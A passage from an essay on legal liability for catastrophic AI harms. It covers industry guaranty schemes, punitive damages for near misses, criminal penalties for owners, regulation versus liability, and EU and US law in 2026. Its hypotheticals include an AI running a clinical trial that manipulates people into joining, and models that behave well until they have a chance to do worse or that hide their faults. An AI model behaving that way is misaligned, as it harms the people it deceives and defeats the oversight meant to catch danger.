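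Rivals that meet to agree on testing could also collude to delay products, raise prices or set standards that newcomers cannot afford to meet. Friedman thinks American antitrust law would probably allow genuine safety agreements, but he suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. A narrow exemption, for example one covering tests but not release dates or prices, would limit collusion. But it would also exclude a joint decision to slow down, which might reduce the risk of catastrophe more than any other agreement.

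The record of insurance guaranty funds offers limited support for mutual monitoring. *Guaranty Funds and Risk-Taking* (Lee, Mayers and Smith, 1997) found that after states created these funds, property insurers owned by shareholders moved into riskier investments, while those owned by their policyholders did not. Risk should have fallen if the surviving insurers had policed one another. One likely reason for the riskier investments is that customers stopped caring whether their insurer was sound. That would matter less for a catastrophe affecting outsiders, who could not choose the developer, so the study casts more doubt on the monitoring than on the plan as a whole.

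Friedman argues that the losses from any recklessness the scheme encouraged would fall on the industry instead of the public, so rivals would watch each other more closely. He also considers collecting from rivals before the responsible firm is bankrupt, because its failure might pass its staff and technology to someone less careful. That would weaken the firm's incentive to be careful, so he suggests treating the money as a loan that the firm must repay.

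The scheme would make more money available to victims, but a $16 trillion harm could still exceed what the whole industry could pay. A thinly funded firm that rents a model would probably not be a member, so the scheme would cover its accidents only if a court also held the developer liable.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Shareholders, lenders and rivals would all pay after a catastrophe. Weil proposes making developers pay before one, through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. If an AI system does modest harm in a way that shows it could easily have done far more, the developer would pay for the larger risk as well as the harm.

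In Weil's example, a drug company asks an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates others into joining, and some suffer severe side effects. Ordinary damages would cover those injuries. But neither the company nor the developer wanted the system to deceive anyone, and a more capable system with the same fault might have behaved well until it had a chance to do something much worse.

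Suppose 1,000 incidents like this happen for every catastrophe costing $16 trillion. A court could then add $16 billion to the damages in each one. Over time the developer would pay the full expected cost of the catastrophe, in amounts that a company with Anthropic's $237 billion could afford. If only ten incidents happened for each catastrophe, the court would have to add $1.6 trillion to each, which is more than the whole company was worth at its offer price. In general, if n incidents happen for each catastrophe and the company can pay y, the method can cover a catastrophe costing up to

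n × y.

A company with $100,000 and 1,000 warnings could therefore pay for a harm of at most $100 million, a tenth of the $1 billion in the earlier example. Weil recognized that his proposal depends on warnings being common and would accept government approval of new systems if warnings turned out to be rare.

Nobody knows n, the number of warning incidents for each catastrophe, because no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. If a court thought there were 100 incidents for each catastrophe when there were really 1,000, it would award $160 billion, about two-thirds of Anthropic's money, for a single incident. If it thought there were 10,000, it would award $1.6 billion. Weil would like AI safety researchers to develop ways of estimating these risks. Until they do, each case would depend on which expert witness a judge or jury believed.

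Developers might also train a model to avoid the mistakes that lead to lawsuits, which could halve a company's punitive damages without making a catastrophe less likely. A model that concealed its faults would cause the same problem even if the developer did nothing to encourage it. Courts could respond by raising the damages for each remaining incident, but they would need to know that incidents had become a less informative warning of catastrophe.

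The constitutional limit on punitive damages in the United States is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be lawful. If the break-in at Hugging Face had cost the company $50 million, a $16 billion punitive award would be 320 times the compensation. But in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm if it had succeeded. Punitive damages also normally require proof of malice or recklessness. A legislature could remove that requirement, but not the constitutional limit.

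In a 2024 letter to California lawmakers, who were considering a safety bill, Anthropic favored holding developers responsible for actual catastrophes over enforcing rules in advance. Weil replied that this approach would do nothing to deter extinction, and that even a disaster that killed a million people could bankrupt the developer.

### Prison and rules set in advance

A criminal fine on a company is limited by the company's assets, as damages are, but a prison term for its owner is not. Suppose the owner of the 100 AI-run companies would pay $20 million to avoid prison, and a quarter of accidents would lead to a conviction. The threat of prison would cost the owner about $500,000 a year, fifty times the expected loss through the companies. Halving the risk of an accident would save the owner about $250,000 instead of $5,000. Outsiders would gain $50 million, so even with the threat of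 prison, the owner would gain far less than they would from reducing the risk when the harm is this large.

Prosecutors have trouble convicting people who give orders from a distance. Don Blankenship ran Massey Energy when an explosion at its West Virginia coal mine killed 29 people in 2010. A jury convicted him of conspiring to violate mine safety rules, a misdemeanor, and acquitted him of the more serious charges. He served a year in prison.

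In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president for violating federal food and drug law, after inspectors found rats in a company warehouse. The government did not have to prove that he meant to break the law, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation. His fine was only $250. If a legislature applied that rule to whoever sets an AI agent's permissions, owners could not escape liability by staying out of the details. Long prison sentences without proof of fault would be harder to justify, and they might discourage careful people from running useful businesses.

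Governments can also require precautions before any harm happens. In a 1984 article, Shavell argued that regulation works better when injurers cannot pay or may escape being sued, and that liability works better when injurers understand the risk better than regulators do. Both conditions hold for frontier AI. Weil thinks nobody yet knows how to write rules that would make advanced AI safe, short of a worldwide ban on systems above some level of capability. Friedman adds that rules go out of date quickly. For example, a law that covers only models above a certain size would miss a smaller model that became dangerous.

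Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, disagrees. He argues that liability is "actively perverse" in certain respects because society depends heavily on developers to discover what their systems might do. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to investigate and reduce the risks directly. Anthropic's warning that its public statements could be used against it in court is consistent with his concern.

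Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree mainly about who can find the danger. If only developers can, an inspector will learn little, and the law has to give developers a reason to look. An inspector who can test the models needs less cooperation from the developer, and can stop a company with $100,000 as easily as one with $100 billion. For small firms that rent a model, it is probably more practical to apply such rules to the model's supplier, since an authority that tried to inspect thousands of them would soon run out of staff.

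### The law in late 2026

European Union member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. Victims will have to show that the software or other product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence, and to presume a defect if the company refuses or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

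The 1985 directive let countries set a cap of €70 million or more on a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products. The new directive does not allow a cap, so a producer can lose everything it has. Article 8 of the new directive also lets countries set up schemes, preferably without public money, to compensate victims whose producer is insolvent. These schemes pay victims without giving owners any more to lose. Only individuals can claim under the directive, for death, injury, damage to property they do not use solely for work, and lost personal data. If an AI agent attacked a company's systems, the company would have to rely on other law.

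The EU's AI Act allows fines before any harm occurs. A provider of a general-purpose AI model can owe up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At $68 billion a year in revenue, Anthropic's maximum would be about $2 billion. A start-up with only $100,000 could not pay a €15 million fine.

Liability for AI in the United States rests mainly on state law, which judges develop case by case. Ramakrishnan suggests that judges let victims recover for financial or emotional harm when a model acts much like a person committing a serious wrong, and that they adopt a rule from product law that lets courts infer fault when a model malfunctions. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The state can seek up to $1 million for each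 violation, an amount Anthropic earns in about eight minutes.

Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) describes lawsuits and federal bills that would hold developers liable for some of what their systems produce. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced one such bill, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. It would let people sue developers under federal product liability rules and stop developers from using contracts to waive that liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from lawsuits over mistakes made when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided the developers publish information about how the systems work. The loss would then fall on the professional, who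 usually has less money than the developer but often has insurance. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, would go further by shielding developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer must have published safety reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that negligently caused $1 billion of property damage could therefore owe nothing, while one that caused $900 million could owe all of it. A company rich enough to pay for the harm it causes has an incentive to prevent it, and the shield would remove that incentive only for the largest accidents.
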